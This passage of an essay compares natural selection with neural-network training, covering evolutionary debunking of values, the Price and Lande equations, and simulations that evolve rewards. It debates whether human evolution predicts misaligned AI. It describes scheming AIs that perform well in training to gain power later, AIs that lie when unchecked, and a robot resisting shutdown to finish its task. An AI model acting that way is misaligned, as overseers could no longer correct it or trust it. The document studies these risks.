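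Repeated dealings seem to matter too. Vampire bats feed hungry companions by regurgitating blood, and Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson (2013) found that past help was a much better predictor than relatedness of which companions a bat fed. But cooperation in raising young can coexist with lethal competition over whose young survive. Meerkats babysit and feed one another's pups, yet dominant females often kill the pups of subordinates. In the survey of mammals by Gómez and colleagues, meerkats had the highest rate of killing one another, which accounted for about 19% of their deaths.

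Social insects can care for each other extensively without anything that looks like compassion. Matabele ants, which raid termites in Africa, carry injured nestmates home and treat their wounds. Erik Frank and colleagues (2018) found that about 80% of injured ants died within a day when kept apart from their nestmates, compared with about 10% of those treated. Yet ants usually attack members of other colonies, and honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. This supports Soares's point that other mechanisms can do what kindness does in humans.

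Helping companions has evolved many times, in animals as distantly related as monkeys, bats and birds, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of human ancestry. But sustained concern for any being that can suffer is known only in humans, and many humans lack it.

### Would kindness carry over to a trained mind?

Kindness might arise in AI systems that work with people and one another if it tends to arise in any mind that has to cooperate, but there would be no reason to expect it in AI if it depended on accidents of primate history. The comparison of species suggests a general tendency that depends on conditions such as needing partners and being unable to fool them easily. Sekatskaya similarly expects AI systems to adopt cooperative norms if they live among other agents and cooperation continues to benefit everyone. These conditions might not hold for a very powerful AI, since it might not need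 people.

An AI also lacks the shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because it has no toes or human nervous system and can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own. Danziger's patients suggest that a mind can learn to recognise pain without that shortcut, but an AI could recognise pain and not care. The essay on reward models suggests a more hopeful possibility, that an AI trained on human writing might represent human experiences and its own in similar ways, and some concern might carry over. This is speculation about how such systems work inside, and evidence from animals can't settle it.

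Soares and Sekatskaya consider whether an AI that could rewrite itself would keep any kindness it had. Soares thinks it might replace kindness with tools that serve the same purpose. Sekatskaya compares the choice to being offered a pill that would stop people caring about babies, which people who care about babies would refuse. Her example is a good reason to think a mind would protect values it fully endorses, but a weaker reason to think it would protect kindness that conflicts with its other aims.

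### What authority do evolved values have?

Even if engineers could give an AI human values, they would still have to decide whether it should act on them. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". If selection could have given us such different convictions, it is unclear why we should trust the ones we have.

In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street turned this worry into a dilemma for people who believe that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes. If selection shaped our values without regard to those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two matched. If selection guided us towards the truths, we need to explain how knowing them helped our ancestors reproduce. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants,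 whether or not the feeling was correct.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain debunking arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to debunking arguments, learning that selection produced a belief undermines it in the same way.

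Some philosophers reply that the argument would also undermine our other beliefs, because selection shaped the abilities behind those too. David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is generally good, selection would have pushed our values roughly in the right direction. Critics object that this assumes a moral truth in order to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Street argues that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. On this view, values are not mistaken simply because they evolved, but beings with different values, including aliens or AI systems, might have different moral truths.

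Other debunking arguments target only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that selection explains why we favour ourselves but not why anyone would value everyone's welfare impartially, so only the selfish values lose their support. If they are right, impartial kindness, which seems the least likely kind to evolve again, is also the kind that debunking threatens least. But a value that arose by cultural accident is no guide to moral truth either. Someone who came to value everyone equally because of a religious belief, for example, would need another reason to do so after losing that belief.

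Dale and Saad point out that the most sweeping version of the argument would leave AI developers with no values to aim for. Developers could not avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Even a false argument could cause trouble if an AI found it convincing and abandoned the values its developers had given it. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach that takes several moral views into account.

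Yudkowsky and Soares consider such questions less urgent than keeping AI from killing everyone, an aim they expect most people to share. That agreement wouldn't satisfy Street, because selection would have made most people want to survive whether or not survival was good. But developers have to use some values, and an argument that undermines all values equally is no reason to replace concern for human survival with another.

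## How closely does natural selection resemble the training of a neural network?

Selection and gradient descent both work by many small improvements, and in simple cases their equations are nearly the same. They differ more in what they change, because gradient descent adjusts the network itself, while selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn.

### Two equations with the same shape

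Suppose deeper beaks help a population of birds to crack seeds. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation for how fast the average bird changes:

Δz = G × β.

Δz is the change in the trait's average over one generation. G is the genetic variance, which measures how much the birds' genes make them differ in that trait. β is the slope of fitness, or how much each extra unit of the trait raises a bird's fitness relative to the average. If G is 0.5 and each extra millimetre of beak depth raises relative fitness by 0.2, the average beak deepens by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 millimetres per generation.

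In gradient descent, the corresponding equation is

change in parameter = −(learning rate) × (slope of error).

The minus sign is there because training lowers an error, while selection raises fitness. For example, a network might have one parameter, w, which it multiplies by its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, the network answers 2 and its squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.01, w rises by 0.16 to 1.16. The error falls to about 13.5, and further steps bring w close to 3, which gives the right answer.

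In both equations, a step is a slope multiplied by something that determines how far to move. In basic gradient descent, this is the learning rate, a single number that an engineer chooses for all parameters. In Lande's equation, it is the genetic variation that the population happens to have. If none of the variation in the birds' beaks is genetic, beaks will stay the same from one generation to the next, however useful a deeper beak would be.

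With several traits, G also records how they vary together. Suppose genes for deeper beaks also tend to lengthen wings, with a covariance of 0.3. Average wing length then increases by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 millimetres per generation, even if it makes no difference to survival. In González-Forero's simulation, brains grew in much this way, as a by-product of selection that directly favoured only ovarian follicles.

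In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) points out that strong selection also uses up the variation it depends on. As the best variants spread, the others disappear, and evolution in that direction slows until mutation produces new variants.

### Finding the slope by trial and error

Mutation produces variants, and differences in how many offspring they leave reveal the slope of fitness, even though nature has no formula for it. Engineers imitate this with evolution strategies, training methods that try random changes to a network's parameters and then move the parameters towards the changes that scored well.

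The tiny network shows why this works. Setting w to 1.1 gives an error of 14.44, and setting it to 0.9 gives 17.64. The error falls by 3.2 as w rises by 0.2, so the slope is −16, the same figure that calculus gives. A computer can estimate the slope this way even when nobody can write the score as a formula, for instance when the score is how far a robot walked before falling over.

Testing a million parameters one at a time would take far too long, so evolution strategies change all of them at random at once and score many such variants. They then estimate the slope for each parameter as

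average of (score × random change) ÷ (variance of the random changes).

Helpful changes tend to appear in variants with good scores, so they survive the averaging, while irrelevant changes mostly cancel out. Enough of the irrelevant changes remain that, with a million parameters and 1,000 variants, a typical step goes about 30 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the true slope. Gradient descent avoids this waste through backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and finds the slope for every parameter in one pass. Evolution strategies can still succeed with enough trials. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2017 to train networks to play Atari games, spreading the trials over many computers.

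Natural selection is closer to an evolution strategy than to backpropagation, because counting a bird's surviving chicks doesn't show which of its genes helped.

### A common form

Frank derives both kinds of step from an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz = Cov(w, z) + E(w × δ).

Here w is relative fitness, which averages 1, rather than a parameter as before, and δ is the difference in the trait between offspring and their parents. The first term, the covariance, measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The second is the average of δ, with parents weighted by their number of offspring.

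Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a relative fitness of 0.8, and the other half has a value of 3 and a fitness of 1.2. The average value starts at 2. In the next generation 40% have the lower value and 60% the higher one, so the average rises to 2.2, an increase of 0.2, which equals the covariance. If mutation also makes every offspring's value 0.05 lower than its parent's, the second term is −0.05 and the average rises only to 2.15.

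Frank then rewrites the covariance as a slope times a variance. In the example, fitness rises by 0.4 as the trait rises by 2, so the slope is 0.2. The variance is 1, so the product is again 0.2. This form is Lande's equation, provided that offspring fully inherit the trait. If the variants move closer to the average until they all sit at one point, the slope across the population becomes the slope at that point, which is what gradient descent uses. No variance is left to determine the size of the step, so an engineer has to choose it.

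The general form is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

θ stands for the traits or parameters, f for the slope, and M for whatever determines how far a step goes in each direction. The term b covers changes that don't come from the current slope. One example is the effect of mutation, and another is momentum, a common training technique in which each step partly continues the previous ones. ξ is random noise. Frank shows that many other methods fit the same form, including Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

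The derivation explains why ideas transfer so easily between biology and machine learning, but it can't be used to predict what kind of mind natural selection or training will produce. Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis", since the Price equation is true by definition of any change in an average. It applies equally to beaks, human motives and programs that learn to filter spam.

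### What selection can't adjust directly

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. With four possible letters at each position, it can hold about 6.2 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each connects to 1,000 others, listing the connections would take about 3,000 trillion bits, or half a million times the capacity of the genome.

Genes therefore can't specify a brain connection by connection. They can provide rules for growing one, such as which types of cell should link up, and rules for how experience changes the links. Such rules can enable a foal to walk within hours of birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour depends on inherited wiring rules rather than clever learning, and that a small genome favours rules that work in many situations. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit because it sets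 every connection in a network separately. In this respect, a network's parameters are more like the connections in a brain than like genes.

Selection also provides feedback slowly, about once a generation, and humans have had only around 10,000 generations in the past 300,000 years. Training can update a large language model a million times in a few months, each time based on errors in predicting millions of words. Selection tests a whole population at once, but it provides very little information about each individual.

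An animal's senses, by contrast, provide information throughout its life. *Learning and evolution* points out that this information reveals only very indirectly how well the animal is doing or how it could raise its fitness. Evolution can make it useful by turning some sensations, such as sweetness, into rewards that arrive within seconds.

Finally, nobody chooses what selection favours. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note that engineers supply the reward in AI, while evolution supplies it in animals. They also doubt that evolution is mainly a search for the best solution. Organisms only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and a lineage can escape competition by taking up a new way of life. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, for example, and it makes little sense to ask which is better.

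The practical difference is that developers can pick the training data, examine a half-trained network, change the reward or start again, while evolution has nobody to do any of these things.

### How learning changes what evolves

Selection acts on brains that learn, so what an animal inherits is partly a starting point for learning. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simple model to show how much difference this can make. In Frank's simplified version, each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one string brings success. A random string has about a one in a million chance of being right. A string with 19 correct digits does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour strings that are nearly right over those that are completely wrong.

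Now suppose that each individual can try out changes during its life, and that on each try, every digit has a 10% chance of flipping from its inherited value. A string with two wrong digits then hits the target on about 0.15% of tries, and a string with one wrong digit on about 1.35%. Being one digit closer makes success nine times as likely, so selection can now favour closer strings. Offspring inherit their parent's original string, not the solution it found, but over the generations the inherited strings still move towards the target. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

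### Which part of evolution corresponds to training?

Nature has two levels of learning, evolution and learning within a lifetime, so the comparison with AI can be drawn in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues treated selection as the training process and the human brain as the trained model, and Soares and Yudkowsky generally do the same. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and the brain, argued in 2021 that learning within a lifetime is the better match for training, and that evolution corresponds to the work of the researchers who design the learning system. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a similar case in 2023.

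| | Selection as training | Selection as design |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' trial and error with network designs, rewards and training methods |
| The genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward |
| Within-lifetime learning | What a finished model picks up while in use | Gradient descent |
| The adult brain | The model in use | The trained model |
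| Prediction | A model may acquire motives unlike its training objective, as humans did | A model's motives will depend on the rewards and data it meets in training, as a person's depend on pleasure, pain and upbringing |
| Who prefers it | Hubinger and colleagues, Soares, Yudkowsky | Byrnes, Pope |

The small size of the genome favours the second mapping. Gradient descent and within-lifetime learning both adjust a very large number of connections in response to frequent feedback, while selection adjusts a much smaller set of genetic instructions.

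The first mapping also has some support. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation without changing its parameters, and it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. In this it resembles an animal whose learning is lost when it dies, and training resembles evolution, the slower process that produced the ability to learn.

The choice of mapping matters because each calls for different evidence. Under the first, we should compare what people want with what raised their ancestors' fitness, and under the second, with what their brains' reward systems respond to. The second comparison also reveals a gap, since many people would refuse a drug that offered constant pleasure, but that gap may be narrower. The second mapping is closer to the mechanism by which a network's connections come to produce motives. A few writers prefer to compare training with animal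 breeding, because breeders choose what to favour.

### Simulations with both levels

Researchers can simulate both evolution and learning in a computer and see what rewards evolve. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) did this with simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators and obstacles. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One controlled its actions and changed as it learned. The other stayed fixed for life and rated how well things were going, and these ratings served as the creature's reward. Creatures that inherited rewards for harmful actions, such as approaching predators, became steadily better at those actions and tended to die out. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longer than those that could do only one.

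Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, draw the general lesson that learning improves an animal's fitness only if the animal has some inborn way to evaluate what it does. This way of evaluating has to evolve along with the behaviour being evaluated.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether fitness itself, the obvious choice for an inborn evaluation, is also the best one. Their simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, which refilled it. The outer objective, which stood in for fitness, was the number of meals the agent ate in its lifetime. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each with an agent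 that learned from scratch.

When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward gave it 0.7 or 0.3 for having just eaten, and also 0.1 or 0.2 for being hungry beside a box it had just opened. The agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. With the best reward that depended only on eating, it mostly waited beside one box and ate less.

In a second version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward again made opening boxes more attractive than doing nothing, so the agent learned its way around before there was anything to eat. Some other rewards made agents so keen on opening boxes that they neglected to eat.

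An agent that could already work out the best behaviour would gain nothing from the extra reward for opening boxes. The reward helps a real learner because its time is limited, and it would otherwise have to find food by luck before it had any reason to open a box. So a mismatch between motive and outer objective can be a good solution rather than a failure of selection. The mismatch can still cause trouble later, because an agent that enjoyed opening boxes would keep opening them even if they became permanently empty, much as people eat sucralose.

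Researchers can also design training to match natural selection. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward function under which an agent that maximises its reward also maximises its evolutionary fitness. This is feasible in a simulation because the computer can track every copy, which no animal can do.

Evolved rewards can favour other individuals as well. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) used games in which the group does best if players restrain themselves, but each player is tempted not to. The researchers evolved the players' inner rewards separately from their behaviour, and scored those rewards by the total that all players earned.

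### Do the same conditions produce the same motives?

In these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success. Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) came closer to nature by setting no score. Simulated prey and predators gained energy by eating and spent it by living and moving. They bred when they had plenty of energy and died if they ran out. Newborns inherited, with random mutations, how rewarding they found eating, moving, and seeing prey or predators, but they had to learn all their behaviour from scratch.

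In three of Kanagawa and Doya's five simulation runs, prey evolved over about 500 generations to dislike seeing predators, as one would expect, and this dislike worked like fear. In the other two runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. They also found it strongly rewarding to see other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups replaced the need for each animal to flee.

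Both solutions could exist side by side. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One kept together in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the other. Predators with larger mouths, which caught prey more easily, led to stronger fear. Stationary pits that drained energy did not lead to fear.

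The five runs had the same rules and differed only in chance events, yet they produced opposite attitudes to the same danger. This is a reason to doubt that an outer objective determines which motives will serve it, even when the environment is fully known. Five runs with very simple creatures can't show how common such reversals are in nature, where a liking for predators seems rare.

### Evolving rewards to train better AI

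Engineers now search for rewards that improve AI systems. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) gave agents extra rewards for affecting the world, reaching unfamiliar situations and getting nearer the goal. Evolutionary algorithms set how much each reward counted at different stages of training, and selected these settings only by how well the agent did its task.

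On a task that required finding a key and unlocking a door, the best schedule averaged 0.744 over ten new training runs, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. On a second task, one algorithm's schedule scored 0.902, slightly better than the task reward's 0.871, but two others averaged only 0.266 because seven of their ten agents failed completely. The search had scored each schedule on a single training run, so a schedule could win by luck. Natural selection has a similar problem because some animals survive by chance, but it tests a gene in many bodies.

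Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, used one language model to write rewards for another. The first model wrote a formula that combined whether the second completed its task with three scores for its steps early, midway and late in the attempt. The second model trained on this reward, and its success rate on separate tasks became the reward for the first. The first model, which is the outer level, therefore learns by reinforcement rather than by selection.

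After training on four types of simulated household task, the second model succeeded at 65.0% of tasks from two new types. It succeeded at 29.7% when rewarded only for completing the task, and at 30.5% when the reward was a plain average of the four ingredients. As with the boxes, the most effective reward was not a direct measure of success.

This setup implements the second mapping, with an automated process designing the reward instead of researchers. Anyone can read the reward formula and see how it differs from the outer objective, but they can't tell from it what the second model has come to want, if it wants anything.

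## Does human evolution show that AI will not want what it is trained for?

Nobody can tell from an AI's reward formula what it will want, so writers on alignment have looked for an earlier case whose outcome we know. They most often cite human evolution. Selection favoured reproduction and produced people who want many other things, so an AI may not want what its developers train it for. Some writers take this as a warning of what could go wrong, while others use it in an argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

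### How an essay about people became an argument about AI

Yudkowsky's early essays used evolution mainly to explain human nature. *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) discusses why people want so many things, when a designer who wanted only descendants could have made people want only descendants too. A grandmother with that single desire would look after her grandchildren until she became too ill to be worth feeding, then kill herself. Part of the explanation is that ancestral brains had no concept of fitness to aim at, since natural selection was first understood less than two centuries ago. Selection could only favour simpler desires that usually led to descendants, and people ended up with a great many of them.

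In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues applied the comparison to machine learning. They called it a failure of outer alignment when a developer chooses the wrong training objective, and a failure of inner alignment when the objective is right but the AI pursues something else. They worried most that an AI might keep its skills in a new situation but not its apparent goal, as in their example of the red doors. In the footnote where they warned against close scrutiny of the comparison with evolution, they also called it "to some extent, an existence proof", a term for evidence that something can happen, but not of how often it does.

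Yudkowsky went further in a widely read 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that human evolution is the only known case of an optimiser producing a general intelligence, and that this intelligence did not pursue the optimiser's objective. He and Soares later gave the idea a chapter in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's core argument, as the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is that knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what that mind will want in other circumstances, so we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful.

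### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument has six premises and two conclusions:

1. Selection kept whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as food, love and respect.
3. These motives led to descendants in ancestral conditions, but often don't in modern ones.
4. Training an AI is similar in the way that matters, because it keeps whatever scores well and doesn't set motives directly.
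5. *Weak conclusion:* a trained AI may want something other than its training objective, and the two may come apart in new circumstances.
6. Developers won't find and correct the important differences before the AI is too powerful to stop.
7. A very powerful AI that wanted the wrong things would be disastrous for people.
8. *Strong conclusion:* very powerful AI built with current methods will be disastrous.

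Soares draws a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes nobody will dispute that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. He expects more argument over his further claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness.

The book's argument depends on the strong conclusion. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) could destroy humanity, that it "almost surely will want something that, as a side effect, destroys us", and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The comparison with evolution mainly concerns the second claim.

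The evidence on family size and sperm donation supports the claims about human motives in premises 2 and 3. Inclusive fitness only approximates what selection favours, but that is enough for premise 1. Critics have mostly accepted these facts but disputed what follows from them.

### Are modern people an old model in a new place?

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) objects to how the argument uses premise 3. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI's abilities that would defeat efforts to align it. Pope argues that modern people are not ancestral minds in a new environment, because brains learn throughout life from pleasure, pain and mistaken predictions. A Stone Age child and a modern child start with much the same genes but learn from different experiences, so they are like two separate training runs. If they grow into different adults,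 this shows that different training produces different minds, not that a trained mind will start to pursue something else when its circumstances change.

Modern people crave ice cream because eating it has rewarded them, as we would expect of anything that learns from rewards. A forager who had never tasted it wouldn't crave it. Similarly, a developer who didn't want an AI to seek ice cream could avoid rewarding it for doing so.

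Pope thinks no sensible developer would train an AI the way evolution produced human minds. Evolution built a brain that learns for decades without supervision, from rewards that are not defined in terms of fitness. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other manufacturers can learn nothing from its crashes because none of them would do that.

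*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* objects that this company's crashes would be worth studying if it had made the world's best cars until recently, because they would show how well builders recognise obvious dangers. Pope replied that the objection was based on a misunderstanding of his essay, which had rejected two particular patterns of argument.

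Byrnes gives a better reply in *Sharp left turn discourse*, accepting Pope's description of the brain and changing the comparison to fit it. He also thinks training corresponds to learning within a lifetime. He imagines an engineer called Ev who designs people's inborn drives for life on the savannah. People then fill the world with ice cream and cola, and some dislike the appetite Ev gave them so much that they take Ozempic. Each person is a fresh training run, but the drives still fail to do what Ev intended. AI developers are in Ev's position if they design a reward for some situations and the AI then learns from it in others.

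Pope's objection succeeds against the simplest version of the argument. Human behaviour can't show what happens when a mind that has stopped learning meets new circumstances, because human minds never stop learning. This limitation matters most for AI systems whose parameters stay fixed after training. An AI that kept learning from rewards while in use would be more like a person, so its developers could learn more from Ev's mistakes.

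### Could selection have aimed at fitness?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to another difference, which concerns premise 4. Selection couldn't have made early humans want fitness, because they had no concept of it. But language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to be honest and helpful. So the explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* for people's many other desires doesn't carry over to AI.

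Carlsmith accepts that understanding honesty doesn't make anyone honest. He argues only that an AI is more likely to acquire a motive if it already has the relevant concept. He also thinks pessimists are inconsistent about evidence. In his view, if they treat an AI's strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard, they should treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easier.

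Yudkowsky and Soares also stress how much selection and gradient descent differ, but they think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when to be loyal and when to cheat. Our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends, and the simplest way to make them seem so was to make them good friends. They also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store suitable behaviour for a vast number of situations, so it needs this shortcut less. An AI can learn to talk like a friend without becoming one, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

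Carlsmith gives a reason to think that training can produce the motives developers want, while Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to think it can produce the same behaviour without them. Both arguments weaken the human precedent. If people became truly honest because the genome is small, and don't want fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it, then people are a poor guide to minds that developers train without either limitation. Premise 4 still holds if it claims only that training rewards behaviour and leaves open which motives produce it.

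### What does the human case add?

This modest form of the argument doesn't depend on biology. Suppose developers reward an AI for answering truthfully when the developers know the answer. They may get an honest AI, or one that lies whenever nobody can check. Both would score equally well in training, so training alone can't determine which one the developers get.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, doubted in an online discussion that people's interest in things other than their genes is a further reason for concern. He would be more worried if people cared only about their genes, because they would then have no objection to killing in itself and would avoid it only when it didn't help spread their genes.

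Garfinkel suggested looking instead at how a particular motive has carried over to new conditions. Ancestors who were violent at random often died or became outcasts, but violence was sometimes advantageous, and on a high estimate our ancestors killed an average of 0.25 people each. Most people now find it very hard to kill anyone and will make large sacrifices to avoid it. But strong enough incentives overcome this aversion, and a small minority of people barely have it. It is also weaker when the method is unlike anything our ancestors used, such as a drone strike instead of a rock. Garfinkel gave it a B− as a precedent for training AI systems not to murder people.

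The person he was debating thought this too generous, because developers won't train AI in anything like ancestral conditions. The same respondent suggested a narrower use for the human case, as a good counterexample to the assumption that the simplest motive compatible with training will be the one the developers wanted.

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asks whether the comparison has helped anyone predict other facts about AI. One reply lists some parallels. For example, attackers looking for inputs that fool a neural network can usually beat the defenders, and similar arms races are common in nature. But the reply counts inner optimisers among the more tenuous parallels, and the argument about motives depends on that parallel.

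The narrower use seems to me to fit what the evidence can show, because human evolution is only one case. It shows that a long and powerful process of optimisation can produce minds that don't want what it favours, but not how often this happens.

### Can developers do what selection could not?

The strong conclusion also depends on premise 6, that developers won't find and correct the important differences in time. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this premise in a review of the book. He thinks evolution is a good way to explain to a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce the intended motives, but a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. He argues that developers are trying to build AI that will keep to its intended goals in new environments, whereas nothing in evolution was trying to produce beings who would pursue fitness in new environments.

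Developers also have tools that selection lacked. They can observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they choose because it might misbehave there. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training and partly examine how it works inside. They can also train it out of any general desire to copy itself or gain power, which selection strongly favoured.

Jeremy Gillen, who works on alignment, replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the purpose of the comparison. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and some examples of odd AI behaviour to support only the premise that motives depend on training in complicated, poorly understood ways. This premise shows only that alignment requires competent people. The book adds that many of the complications are hard to notice or fix. The worst may appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated for a long time, reflected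 on and corrected its own aims, or built new AI systems.

One critic replied that few readers would take the book's argument so narrowly. Even if Gillen is right about the argument's structure, MacAskill's list still matters, because testing and inspection help developers notice complications and detailed control over training helps fix them. Evolution offers almost no evidence about how well such efforts work, since nobody was making them while humans evolved.

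Problems that appear late are harder to answer. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky, imagines a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The ruler can test the general's behaviour only while the army is too small for a coup, so the tests don't reveal what will happen once it is large enough. Max Harms shares Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism, but in *Max Harms's Shortform* he agrees with MacAskill that the comparison with evolution has limited value. He differs from MacAskill largely in expecting more incompetence from the people who will have to use these tools.

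Human history is weaker evidence than it might seem for the worry that problems will appear late. Birth rates fell only recently, but the motives behind the fall are much older. Stone Age parents would presumably have refused to give up their love for their children in return for something that spread their genes better. Anyone who asked them would have learned, long before contraception, that they didn't want fitness for its own sake, though this kind of test works only if the answers are honest.

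### Three reasons to do well in training

An AI might have a reason to answer dishonestly. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes AIs by why they perform well in training, and each type has a human counterpart. Some might value reward itself, like the few sperm donors who want as many copies of their genes as possible. Others might value something that usually came with reward in training, as most people value sex, love and their own children. Still others might pursue reward as a means to something else, like a king who wants sons only to keep the throne in the family, or a farmer who wants children to work the land.

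In a farming village, all these people might have eight children. Their different motives would show only when circumstances changed. Given a tractor and a pension, the farmer might have no children, while a neighbour who loved children might have two and the person who wanted gene copies would still have eight.

Carlsmith is most concerned about what he calls schemers, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He imagines an employee whose brain is connected to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make the employee better at engineering widgets. The employee would rather compose music and hopes to escape one day. Engineering widgets as well as possible might be the best way to keep the machine from changing the employee's love of music.

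Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI somewhat more capable than people, if developers used standard methods and the AI understood its situation. He also saw reasons for hope. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which might lower an AI's performance, and until an AI understands that it is being trained, training will work against any goal that leads it to sacrifice reward.

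Human evolution is little help in judging that estimate. Our ancestors didn't know selection existed, and it didn't alter their motives during their lifetimes, so they had no reason to protect their motives from it. Gradient descent does change the system that is acting, and an AI that has learned about its training could take this into account. In this respect, the comparison with evolution may make AI look safer than it is.

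### Would an AI have values of its own?

The arguments so far assume that a powerful AI will want something. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that current AI systems have no values of their own, because nothing ever selected them to survive. A living thing must keep repairing and rebuilding itself or it dies, so selection has given animals many inner checks that steer them away from harmful actions before those actions kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks all our values grew out of such checks.

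An AI has nothing similar at stake. If the electricity fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff try to restart it. It picks up preferences from human writing and feedback, but Heylighen distinguishes these "acquired preferences" from the inherent values of living things. He traces the desire to dominate to competition for scarce resources. *The Selfish Machine* similarly suggests that alien life would probably share our selfishness and hunger for power, because alien life would also be a product of selection, and notes that optimists expect AI to be different. People select AI systems for usefulness, and Heylighen expects this to make the systems submissive. He worries more about chatbots that flatter users and confirm their delusions than about ones that seize power.

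This is a good objection to anyone who expects an AI to crave power as some people do. But the argument about training doesn't depend on an inherited craving. A robot that wanted only to deliver a parcel would have a reason to stop people from switching it off on the way. Heylighen replies to arguments of this kind that no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. But the robot only has to recognise that it can't deliver the parcel while it is off.

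Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, in which successful responses survive and unsuccessful ones disappear. If developers reward AI agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, training could favour persistence for much the same reason selection did in animals. Some dangerous motives are less likely in AI because it doesn't have to struggle for survival, but training could still produce motives that it rewards.

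### Must the wrong motives lead to disaster?

Premise 7 is most plausible for an AI that wants to shape the whole future and has the power to do so. Carlsmith accepts that even small errors in such an AI's goals could destroy nearly everything people value. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to take control. Such systems could have strange motives and still behave acceptably. Image classifiers, for instance, can be reliable enough for practical use even though altering a picture in certain ways leads them to make mistakes that no person would make.

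Carlsmith argues that alien motives in AI don't automatically lead to disaster, but he doesn't find this very comforting. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems to turn down chances to gain power if they are smarter than people and have alien motives.

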